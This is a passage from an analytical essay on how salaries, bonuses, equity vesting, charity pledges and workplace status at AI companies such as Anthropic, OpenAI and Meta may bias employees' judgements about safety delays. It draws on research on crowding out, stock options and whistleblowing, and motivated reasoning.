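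Khan found no sign that the bonus had crowded out motivation, since workers who received both the bonus and the sessions visited at least as many households as those who received only the sessions. However, the bonus was very small, at 2.9%. In *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, Gerhards (2013) ran an online experiment with staff of a humanitarian charity and found some crowding out at high rates of pay. At any given rate, the staff still worked harder on projects whose mission they shared.

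A shared mission can also keep people working when conditions get worse. Marvel, Resh and Wen (2018), in *The Persistence of Prosocial Work Effort as a Function of Mission Match*, randomly assigned online participants to work for organisations whose missions they identified with strongly or weakly, then set them unreasonable targets. How strongly people identified with their organisation's mission explained who persisted better than their self-reported willingness to make sacrifices for society.

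This experiment may not be a good reason for an AI company to hire people who love its mission. It measured whether people kept working, and staff devoted to one company's mission may resist a halt that safety requires. Conditions also got worse because demands rose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have accepted a pay cut.

### Fixed salaries and launch bonuses

How a company divides up someone's pay can matter as much as the total. Suppose one evaluator has a fixed salary of $400,000, and another has a salary of $340,000 plus a $60,000 bonus if a model launches by the end of the quarter. Both find a worrying result, and another month of tests would delay the launch past the deadline. The second evaluator would lose $60,000 by asking for those tests, while the first would lose nothing. The second may care about safety as much as the first, but the bonus gives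 him a financial reason not to act on it.

Even when he doesn't face such a stark choice, he has a reason to spend his time on whatever brings the launch closer. His manager can see whether the model launched on time but can't easily see how carefully he tested it. Similarly, the Pakistani bonus was based on the number of visits, regardless of what happened during them.

A bonus that depends on the whole company's revenue has a weaker effect on most employees, because few of them can change revenue much. It has a stronger effect on the people who can stop a major release, whose judgement matters most. If a six-month delay would cut an executive's bonus by $2 million, that executive has a financial incentive to find reasons against the delay.

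Rewarding safety with bonuses would cause problems too. Evaluators paid for each flaw they reported would have a reason to report many small flaws and to avoid spending three months on a subtle one that might turn out to be nothing. A company would probably do better to pay evaluators a fixed salary and judge the quality of their work afterwards, including the work that led to false alarms.

A fixed salary protects an evaluator's judgement only if she can disagree without losing her job. If asking for the extra month raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, and her next job would pay $200,000 a year less for three years, the request costs her $60,000 on average, as much as her colleague's bonus. The more her salary exceeds what she could earn elsewhere, the more she loses if her manager dismisses her.

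Anthropic's fixed offers, which Axios described, have some advantages for safety. New employees can't use a rival's offer to bargain for more, and nobody starts with a special deal owed to a manager's favour. But the policy only limits pay differences between people at the same level, not how high that pay is. Managers can also still reward agreeable staff with promotions.

### Getting used to the money

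High pay can make it hard for people to leave a job even if they care about safety as much as ever. Suppose two engineers at an AI company each take home $250,000 a year after tax. One spends $90,000 a year and saves the rest, so after four years she has $640,000, enough to cover about seven years of her spending. The other buys a large house, pays for private schools and spends $235,000 a year. After four years he has saved $60,000, which would cover about three months of his spending.

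Both now conclude that the company is being reckless, and a safety charity offers each of them a job that pays $100,000 after tax. She can accept without changing how she lives, but he would have to sell the house and move his children to new schools, and his family would have a say in the decision. When he joined the company, he might have taken the charity's salary happily, because he was used to living on less.

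This differs from crowding out because his motives may be unchanged, and it can happen with a fixed salary as easily as with a bonus. An interview when he was hired could not have detected it, since he didn't yet have the house. But high pay can also make it easier to leave. The engineer who saved is freer to resign than she would have been on a modest salary, and an employee with several million dollars in the bank may be the freest. An employer or funder that wants people to be able to leave on principle should care about their savings and fixed costs as well as their income.

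### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered very large sums to hire leading researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, and that none of his best people had accepted so far. Within weeks, several well-known OpenAI researchers had left for Meta. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied receiving a signing bonus of that size.

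Amodei said in July that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, though a few left to join it. He refused to match individual offers because he thought it unfair to pay someone far more than an equally skilled colleague just because Meta had picked them out. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, rejected a Meta package that the Wall Street Journal said could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, but he joined Meta in October. Meta disputed the Journal's description of the package.

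Refusing was not necessarily a financial sacrifice, though people admired those who refused and some of them may well have acted on principle. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by October 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that its stock-market listing could value it at $2 trillion. Each existing share rose by less than the company's valuation because Anthropic also issued new shares, but even a tenfold rise would have turned $5 million of shares into $50 million. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, but an employee who was optimistic about Anthropic had a selfish reason to stay.

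Money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Someone who expects to be worth $30 million may turn down another $30 million from Meta because they don't want to leave their friends and an interesting project, because they dislike Meta, or because they think a rival laboratory is more likely to build the most important models. None of these reasons requires any concern about safety.

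Refusing a rival's offer may be weak evidence of commitment to safety when a person's present job pays very well. Suppose 30% of a company's staff are committed to safety and a rival makes an offer to everyone. Of the committed staff, 95% refuse, but so do 75% of the others, because their present job also pays very well. Only 35% of those who refuse are committed, barely more than the 30% among all staff. If the present job paid modestly and only 20% of the others refused, 67% of those who refused would be committed.

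Retention rates have the same weakness. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a large advertising company, was only two points behind Anthropic. The figures also cover people who joined before most of Anthropic's growth, so they are weak evidence about its current workforce.

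Accepting an offer is equally hard to interpret. A researcher might move to Meta because she thinks its safety work is weaker and she could help more there, or because she plans to give the money away.

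## How company shares affect what employees do and say

An employee keeps the salary she has already been paid whatever happens to the company, but the value of her shares depends on how much investors expect it to earn in future years. If the company slows down for safety, or the public learns that something is wrong, shares she earned long ago can lose value.

### How shares discourage leaving and speaking

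Vesting makes resignation expensive, and a rising share price makes it more so. Suppose a company promises a new engineer shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest each year, and the share price triples in the first year. At the end of that year, she owns shares worth $3 million and would forfeit another $9 million by resigning, compared with $3 million at the original price. The company may have judged her correctly when it hired her, but neither side knew then how much she would lose by leaving.

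Start-ups often grant stock options instead, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, called the strike price. An employee who leaves typically has about 90 days to use her vested options before they expire. Suppose she has 100,000 options with a strike price of $2, and the shares are now worth $30. She needs $200,000 to buy them and may also owe tax on the $2.8 million gain. At a tax rate of 40%, she would need about $1.3 million in total. If the company is private and she has no way to sell the shares, she may have to stay or let the options expire.

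Shares also give employees a financial reason to keep quiet about faults that investors don't know about, since revealing one may lower the share price. As with bonuses tied to company revenue, this matters most for people with the power to stop a release. Suppose a safety delay would cut the price by 20%, and two people each hold $10 million in shares. An evaluator whose memo raises the chance of a delay by five percentage points loses $100,000 on average by writing it, while an executive who can order the delay on her own loses $2 million by doing so.

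### Stock options at companies accused of fraud

The closest evidence on whether shares keep employees silent comes from accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined the options that companies gave ordinary staff while misstating their accounts. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) reports that the study covered 663 companies sued over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted 14% more options than companies that had not been accused. Their rate of granting options fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped.

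Call and colleagues found that companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more stock options than companies that whistleblowers exposed. They concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. He wanted further research to rule out other explanations. One possibility is that inflated profits make a company look like a good one to own, so its staff are happy to take options in place of cash, without management having whistleblowers in mind.

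The finding about timing is the stronger of the two, because Call and colleagues also compared each company's grants with its own grants in other years. This rules out explanations based on lasting differences between companies, such as those between a young software company and an old manufacturer. Such differences could still explain the 78% gap. Whistleblowers had targeted only about 10% of the companies, or roughly 66, and these may have differed from the rest in many ways. Morris also notes that the study could include only companies that got caught. If options silenced staff most effectively at companies that nobody caught, the real effect is larger than the study found.

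Experiments can test whether owning stock causes people to keep quiet about fraud, though they rely on imagined frauds. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that people with unrestricted stock were less inclined to report fraud than people with restricted stock. A likely reason is that people who can sell at any time hope to do so before the fraud becomes public, while people who have to hold their stock for years will probably still own it then, and so gain more from stopping the fraud early.

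Scheetz and colleagues ran an experiment with 211 participants, varying how soon the options would vest and whether the market price was above the strike price. When vesting was near, people were more willing to report fraud if their options were valuable than if they were worthless. This is the opposite of what we would expect if valuable options simply kept people quiet. The researchers suggest that people with something to lose wanted to stop the damage to the company.

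They also found that half of the participants who held options said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering a fraud, which is illegal insider trading. Some of those who were willing to report the fraud may therefore have planned to sell first, a less flattering explanation for their willingness. The study is an unfinished working paper about what people say they would do.

These studies make it plausible that shares discourage reporting, especially when the holder can sell soon but hasn't yet. Silence may be easier for AI staff to excuse than for the employees in these studies, because fraud is plainly illegal, while an ambiguous test result usually doesn't involve breaking the law.

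### OpenAI's staff letter and exit agreements

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. He returned within five days, and the sale later went ahead.

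Employees had an obvious financial reason to sign, but they also had others. Many admired Altman, and the directors had given them little explanation for removing him. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked less by threatening to leave than it might seem. The directors hadn't claimed that a particular model was dangerous, so the letter is weak evidence of how the same staff would have reacted to a documented safety problem.

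The episode is more informative about boards. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, so the share sale gave them no personal reason to keep Altman. Their decision to fire him still did not last, because nearly all the employees opposed it and many of them owned equity.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

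Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million. He estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and he was prepared to lose all of it. His refusal was a costly signal of a kind that interviews cannot produce. He gave up his claim before the public knew about the agreements, with no assurance that OpenAI would back down.

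After the report, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, it may still have kept some former employees quiet. Outsiders can't distinguish someone who kept quiet to protect $2 million from someone who had no complaint, so nobody can count the warnings that the agreements prevented.

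### Anthropic since its stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the sums are far larger than those at OpenAI in 2023. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or about $44 million each when divided among 5,300 people.

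At least 400 early hires have holdings worth $100 million or more each, which pulls this mean up. The seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, their combined stake is worth about $139 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, the mean for everyone else is under $18 million. Many recent hires will have only a small part of that, most of it unvested.

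The share price has moved sharply in both directions. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 on 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The next day it fell below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The shares had made up their losses by 3 December and closed at a record, according to a German market report, *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026).

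Anthropic's shares touched $124.17 on 4 December and then fell to $114.44 by 9.47 in the morning, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). An employee whose shares were worth $10 million at the offer price had about $15 million at that peak and $13.8 million a few minutes later. People who get used to losing a million dollars in a morning may worry less about what a safety delay would cost them, or they may start checking the price all day.

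Employees still cannot sell most of these shares. Fore says that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Canelakes reports that restrictions on most holders last up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and that the founders may have to wait a year. An employee with $10 million in shares will therefore be unable to sell at least $5.5 million of them for much of the coming spring. If Anthropic had to halt a major model in March, its staff would face that decision while unable to protect much of their wealth by selling.

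### What a pledge to charity changes

Many of Anthropic's shareholders say they will give away much of the money from their shares. Each founder has pledged 80% of their equity, which ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values at $112 billion in total at the offer price. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion.

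Pledging shares to charity reduces what the owner personally loses when the price falls. If a safety delay cut the share price by 20%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million. If she had irrevocably pledged 80% of them to charity, she would personally lose $0.4 million, but the causes she chose would lose $1.6 million. The table compares this with other arrangements, leaving out tax.

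| What the employee has done | Her private loss | Loss to her chosen causes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the shares | $2.0 million | None |
| Sold half and invested elsewhere | $1.0 million | None |
| Pledged 80%, with no matching | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Pledged 25%, matched one for one | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Pledged 25%, matched three for one | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Given 80% to charities that sold it before the delay | $0.4 million | None |

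The losses to charity may strongly affect her judgement. Suppose she plans to fund malaria prevention and believes that $5,000 saves a life, which is close to common estimates for the most effective charities. A loss of $1.6 million then means about 320 deaths her donation would have prevented. She could oppose the delay for unselfish reasons, and her argument would sound better in a meeting than a complaint about her own shares. If she plans to fund AI safety work, she could even tell herself that a high share price makes AI safer.

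Matching makes this problem worse, because the company pays its match in shares. If an employee with $2 million in shares pledges a quarter of them at a three-for-one match, she and her causes together have $3.5 million at stake in the delay, up from $2 million before the pledge. Someone who cares as much about her causes as about her own money would therefore have more reason to resist the delay after joining the programme.

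If she owns nothing but these shares, the pledge reduces her private loss in dollars but not as a percentage of her wealth. The delay would take her from $10 million to $8 million without a pledge, and from $2 million to $1.6 million with one, a 20% loss either way. If people feel losses in proportion to what they have, the pledge hasn't made the delay any easier for her to accept. Selling half the shares and investing the money elsewhere would have cut the loss to 10%.

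The example also assumes that she cannot change her mind. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. A founder with 240 million shares has about $19.9 billion in stock at the offer price. A 20% fall would cost that founder about $0.8 billion personally if they keep the pledge and about $4 billion if they revoke it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by ABC News, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

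Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, to which it gave about 5% of the company, further links its share price to charity. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which would put the next threshold near $124.50 a share. At that price, 2% of the company is worth about $42 billion. The shares came within 33 cents of the threshold on 4 December. The board doesn't have to add anything when they reach it, and Anthropic has yet to explain the details. But a director who cares about the fund's work could see a safety delay that keeps the shares below the threshold as a $42 billion loss to the public.

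### Whether ownership can make people more careful

Supporters of employee ownership argue that it makes people care about the long run. Someone whose shares will not vest for three years has a reason to stop a fault that could ruin the company in two years. Scheetz and colleagues similarly argue that shareholders should want to stop fraud before it grows. The experiment on restricted stock offers some support, since people who could not sell their shares were more willing to report.

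The argument is strongest for faults that customers would notice and blame on the company, such as an AI agent that deletes their files. It is also stronger at a company that markets itself as careful. The Claude app's rise after Anthropic refused the military deal suggests that a reputation for principle may be worth money to shareholders.

Ownership gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. Suppose that releasing a model on time carries a 5% chance of an accident that would make the company worthless, and that a six-month delay would remove the risk but cut the share price by 20%. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 on average from releasing on time and $2 million from the delay. The delay would be better for her financially only if the chance of an accident were above 20%, or above 40% if the accident would halve the share price instead.

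Most people outside the company would want the delay at a far lower risk than that, because the accident would harm them too. A share's value can't fall below zero, however many people the accident harms. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, shareholders would lose no more than anyone else, so owning shares gives them no extra reason to prevent it.

Shareholders who can sell before an accident have even less reason to be careful. If the employee expects to sell half her shares before any accident, the release costs her only $250,000 on average. She might also sell some before the company announces a delay, but that could happen tomorrow, while an accident may be years away.

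Longer holding periods would help with this, but they would also leave staff more exposed to the cost of a delay, so no single period can make them careful about every kind of risk. Locked shares may be useful for people who guard against fraud or careless products, where the company would pay for most of the damage. They are a poor way to motivate someone who has to judge whether a model could cause a disaster costing far more than the company is worth.

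### Selling early

An employee who sells her shares and invests the money elsewhere no longer has a financial stake in their price. She still has a stake in her unvested shares and in any the company grants her later. This approach also depends on employees choosing to sell.

Many employees keep shares they could sell. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares. Investors then valued the company at $380 billion. The next month, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. By November the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so those who waited did well. But the employees with the most faith in Anthropic's future also kept the most money in it, and they are probably the people most likely to find reasons why a delay is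 unnecessary.

A company could require some staff to sell their shares, especially anyone with a say over releases. It would do best to set the dates well in advance, because an evaluator who could choose when to sell might delay reporting an alarming result until she had sold. A timetable she can't change removes this temptation, although it may force her to sell just before the price doubles. The company could roughly compensate her for that risk with a cash payment that doesn't depend on the later share price.

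### Making gifts final

A binding pledge to charity prevents the owner from reclaiming the money, but the causes she supports still lose if the share price falls. If she instead gives the shares to a charity that sells them at once, neither she nor the charity gains from a hurried release once the sale is complete.

The restrictions that currently prevent many of Anthropic's employees from selling most of their shares also prevent them from giving those shares away. When the restrictions end, the company could keep its match and pay it in cash, or encourage charities to sell quickly. Either would address the problem with matching, which is how long the gifts stay invested in Anthropic. Matching is still useful because it persuades people to give away shares they might otherwise keep. If a one-for-one match led an employee to give away half her holding instead of nothing, it would halve her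 private stake.

A donor's conflict of interest ends only when they no longer hold the shares. How donors' loyalties affect the charities that receive the money is a separate question.

### Making it cheaper to leave and to criticise

Giving former employees years to exercise their options, instead of 90 days, lets them leave without having to raise a large sum of cash. This matters most at private companies, because employees of a listed company who are free to sell can sell some of their shares to cover the cost. Employees who leave still lose their unvested shares, and the longer period may leave them with a stake in the company for ten years after they go.

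A promise never to cancel vested equity because of criticism removes the threat that Kokotajlo faced, but former employees can still lose money if their criticism lowers the share price. A former employee who owns $2 million in shares and publishes a warning that cuts the price by 10% loses $200,000, even if the company does nothing to her. If the company is private, she may also worry that it will exclude her from the next share sale. A rule that treats critics and other former staff alike in those sales would address that worry, provided outsiders can check whether the company follows it.

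Current employees have more to lose, because dismissal usually costs them their unvested shares. The engineer in the earlier example would lose $9 million if her manager found an excuse to fire her. A company could let shares keep vesting for a year when someone leaves after raising a serious, documented concern. Some people would then raise concerns just before leaving to keep their shares vesting. An independent panel could reject the obvious cases, and it may be worth paying a few opportunists to make honest warnings safer.

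### Giving the decision to people without shares

The most direct remedy is to give decisions about safety to people who own no part of the company. Anthropic does this in part. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, should consist of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust's special share carries no right to the company's money.

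The trustees' wealth therefore doesn't depend on when Anthropic releases a model. But the trustees choose directors and do not approve releases. Executives with billions of dollars in shares run the company day to day and know far more than the trustees about its models.

Vacant seats can also weaken the arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in October, before the listing. The trust had the right to choose four of seven directors but had filled only three of those seats, so it had chosen half of the six serving directors. The chief executive, who is one of the largest shareholders, had the deciding vote in a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders cannot see what it would take to overrule or dissolve the trust.

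Anthropic has separated votes from money in other ways too. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how to vote that share. This removes the fear of losing control as a common reason for founders to hold on to their wealth, though they still have a financial interest while they own the stock.

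Staff other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote on limited matters, again without any financial rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for these shares to break ties on some issues. The votes have no market value, but many of the people who cast them also hold millions of dollars in ordinary shares. Their financial interest is the same as if one share carried both voting and financial rights.

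OpenAI's board in 2023 shows the limit of relying on a few people without shares. Even if Anthropic's trustees appointed directors who ordered a halt, 5,300 employees with $232 billion between them could threaten to leave. The directors would be more likely to succeed if they explained the danger and if many of the staff had already sold their shares.

A company could also apply the principle to the people who run its safety tests by paying them in cash instead of shares. For 50 evaluators who would otherwise each receive $2 million a year in shares, this would cost $100 million a year, a small amount for a company that raised $81.3 billion in its listing. The evaluators would have less reason to fear a fall in the share price. But whenever the price rose, they would see colleagues on other teams grow much richer, and the company might struggle to keep them.

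## How status and colleagues change judgement

Employees with shares to protect may conclude that a dangerous model is safe enough, though few would approve one they knew to be dangerous. Caring about AI risk isn't enough to judge how dangerous a particular model is, so an employee's conclusions can drift towards whatever suits her employer, her colleagues and her own standing, even if she cares as much as ever.

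### Wanting a conclusion

Bargaining experiments show how early a personal stake starts to affect honest judgement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews several. Pairs of students read the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for about $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also privately guessed what a judge would award, and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess.

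When students knew their roles before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The students gained nothing by lying in their private guesses, so they probably believed what they wrote. Much of the bias seems to have arisen while they read, as they noticed and remembered the facts that helped their side.

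Warning students about the bias made little difference, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

An engineer on a launch team knows which test results would let the team ship before she sees any. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim and whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. The engineer might repeat every test that shows a danger and accept every test that doesn't. If a test catches a real danger 80% of the time and she reports only dangers that show up twice, she will catch 64% of them. If she insists on a third run, she will catch 51%. She can defend each rerun because it helps weed out false alarms, but repeating only the alarming tests biases her conclusions.

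### Small concessions

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them and can replace them. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in a 2006 paper on auditor independence that this conflict of interest mostly corrupts auditors without their noticing, a process they called moral seduction. An auditor might accept a slightly flattering figure because it falls within the range of reasonable opinion. The next year, the client wants a slightly more flattering one. To object, she would have to explain why she accepted the earlier figure, so she accepts the new one too.

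The theory in the 2006 paper is based on earlier psychological research, but an experiment with 139 working auditors supports part of it. The auditors judged ambiguous accounts while imagining that either the company or an outside party had hired them. Those who imagined being hired by the company were on average about 30% more likely to approve its accounts. No real client was paying them, so imagining the relationship was enough to shift their opinions. The experiment didn't follow auditors over several years, so it doesn't show how far small concessions add up.

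A company's own safety evaluators may be closer to the launch team than an auditor is to a client, since they work for the same employer and often eat together. Suppose an evaluator normally has 15 days to test a model, and for each new release the launch team asks her to take a fifth less time than she had for the last one. Each request seems modest compared with the previous schedule. After five releases she has about five days, although she would have refused to give up ten days at once.

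### Trusted colleagues and a seat at the table

Trusting able colleagues is usually sensible. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and independently reach the same answer, that answer is about 99% likely to be right, assuming both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. But if four of them took their view from the fifth, the figure is still 70%. A new employee who hears the same opinion from five brilliant people in her first month can't easily tell whether they reached it independently, and wanting their respect makes her less inclined to find out.

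Access to important decisions can have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes posts by the AI-risk writer Rob Bensinger, who described many effective altruists at AI laboratories as fixated on power, status and "being in the room where it happens". That is a harsh generalisation, and there are good reasons to want to be in the room, since people who attend the meeting where executives decide on a release can do more for safety.

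An employee who cares about safety may lose her place in important decisions if she objects too often, so she saves her influence for a decision that matters more. This is reasonable once or twice. But models keep getting more capable, so the next decision always looks more important than the present one, and she may keep waiting until she leaves the company, while observers would mistake her waiting for tact.

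### Law students who end up at large firms

Idealistic law students have long entered a profession that pays well for other work. Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues (1996), in *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, followed the University of Wisconsin class of 1976. Before their first lecture, 53% of the students mentioned reform or activist work, such as poverty law, when describing the job they hoped to have five years after graduating. Only 13% of the class took a first job in legal aid, as a public defender or at a non-profit organisation. Among those who had mentioned almost nothing but reform work, the figure was 26%.

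Other schools showed the same pattern. Robert Stover found that the share of University of Denver law students who hoped to work in public interest law fell from a third to a sixth during law school in the late 1970s. At Harvard in the 1980s, Robert Granfield found that as many as 70% of first-year law students wanted such work, but few third-years expected to start anywhere except a large private firm. One student had criticised corporate practice and wanted to work on health care for the elderly. In her third year, she told Granfield she was going to Wall Street and could think of nothing she would like better.

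In *Socialization Effects of Professional School* (1978), Howard Erlanger and Douglas Klegon examined whether law school changed what students at Wisconsin valued. They found some changes in attitudes, but much smaller ones than critics of legal education had suggested, and they called for more attention to the job market. Public interest jobs were limited, so a student who wanted to defend poor clients but could not find a job doing so might join a firm even though her values had not changed.

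*From Idealists to Hired Guns* (Bliss, 2018) draws on 153 interviews conducted over five years at an elite law school. It focuses on students who at first preferred public interest work but accepted jobs at large firms in their second year. Their early commitments were genuine but vague, though they sounded much surer in front of like-minded classmates, partly to fit in. After a year of law school they often still disapproved of corporate law, but they applied to the firms anyway, tentatively, to keep their options open.

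The students' views shifted more during the firms' job interviews. Each student needed a story about why they wanted the job, and told it repeatedly. Many found they had revised their "real answers" about their motives as well as the answers they gave interviewers. Bliss attributes this partly to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing those beliefs.

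For these students, most of the change of mind came after they applied. Large firms recruit early and in an organised way, so a student who is unsure can end up at one without ever deciding to abandon public interest work. Recruitment in AI safety may work similarly. If safety charities had 20 openings a year and frontier companies had 1,000, most graduates who wanted to work on safety would probably join the companies, even if they cared as much as those who joined charities. After a few interviews and a year on the job, they would have good-sounding reasons for being there. A funder that wants fewer of its trainees to go to frontier companies might achieve more by paying for other jobs than by searching for more committed applicants.

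The Wisconsin study also gives some support to judging applicants by past conduct. Among students who began with some interest in reform work, 35% of those who had joined demonstrations in college took a public interest job, compared with none of the 23 who had not, though most of the demonstrators also took other jobs. Of the 17 class members who started in public interest jobs, 14 were doing a different type of work nine years after graduation. The numbers are small, and some of the 14 may have left because they lost their funding or wanted a change, not because they cared less.

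### A letter from a former Anthropic employee

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how these pressures can work on someone inside an AI company. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026. An updated version followed on 1 December.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, and doesn't accuse anyone of greed. But if these people think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they will see keeping it ahead as an altruistic goal, and a safety measure that slows it down will seem to harm the world. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

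This argument for staying ahead weakens as competitors seem more trustworthy, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to go on distrusting OpenAI. People who think of themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work might do harm. Zarkesh found shared biases especially hard to recognise among intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues, and did not fully see "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

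If Zarkesh is right, choosing more altruistic employees could make the problem worse. An altruist who believes the company's success is good for humanity may fight hard against a delay, while someone who wants only money has no special reason to believe that. Screening for altruism doesn't show which beliefs an altruistic candidate will act on.

The letter is one person's recollection, and people who resign have a motive to believe they were right to do so. Zarkesh spent the following three months talking to hundreds of people, including employees of other laboratories, AI safety researchers and journalists, and may have absorbed their views just as employees absorb their colleagues' views. But Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for admitting outside evaluators and delaying its next model, which someone writing out of resentment would probably have left out.

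Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, described a similar experience in his farewell post. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in the organisation and in himself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Employees who stayed and disagree with these accounts have less reason to publish letters, so two of them can't show how common the experience is.

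### The dispute over Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development or delaying a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

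In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that a footnote to the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching dangerous capabilities without comparable protections. The old policy started from a demanding standard that Anthropic could relax if others fell short, while the new one starts from a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk and a list of non-binding safety goals.

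Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that some of the old requirements were unachievable. Anthropic would soon have had to protect its models against theft by government hackers, which he thinks it could have done in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. He also expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone then, it would look alarmist and its competitors would carry on.

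Karnofsky argues that the old policy encouraged motivated reasoning. If staff decided that a model had crossed a certain threshold, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, at enormous cost. He felt great pressure to conclude that models fell below the threshold, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A strict rule can therefore distort the judgement of the people who measure the danger, much as owning shares can.

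Other defenders gave different reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Firstpost, the company said that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. Karnofsky, by contrast, said that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. This variety is weak evidence that the defenders reached their conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. People who do that often give several reasons, but so does any large group that agrees on a decision.

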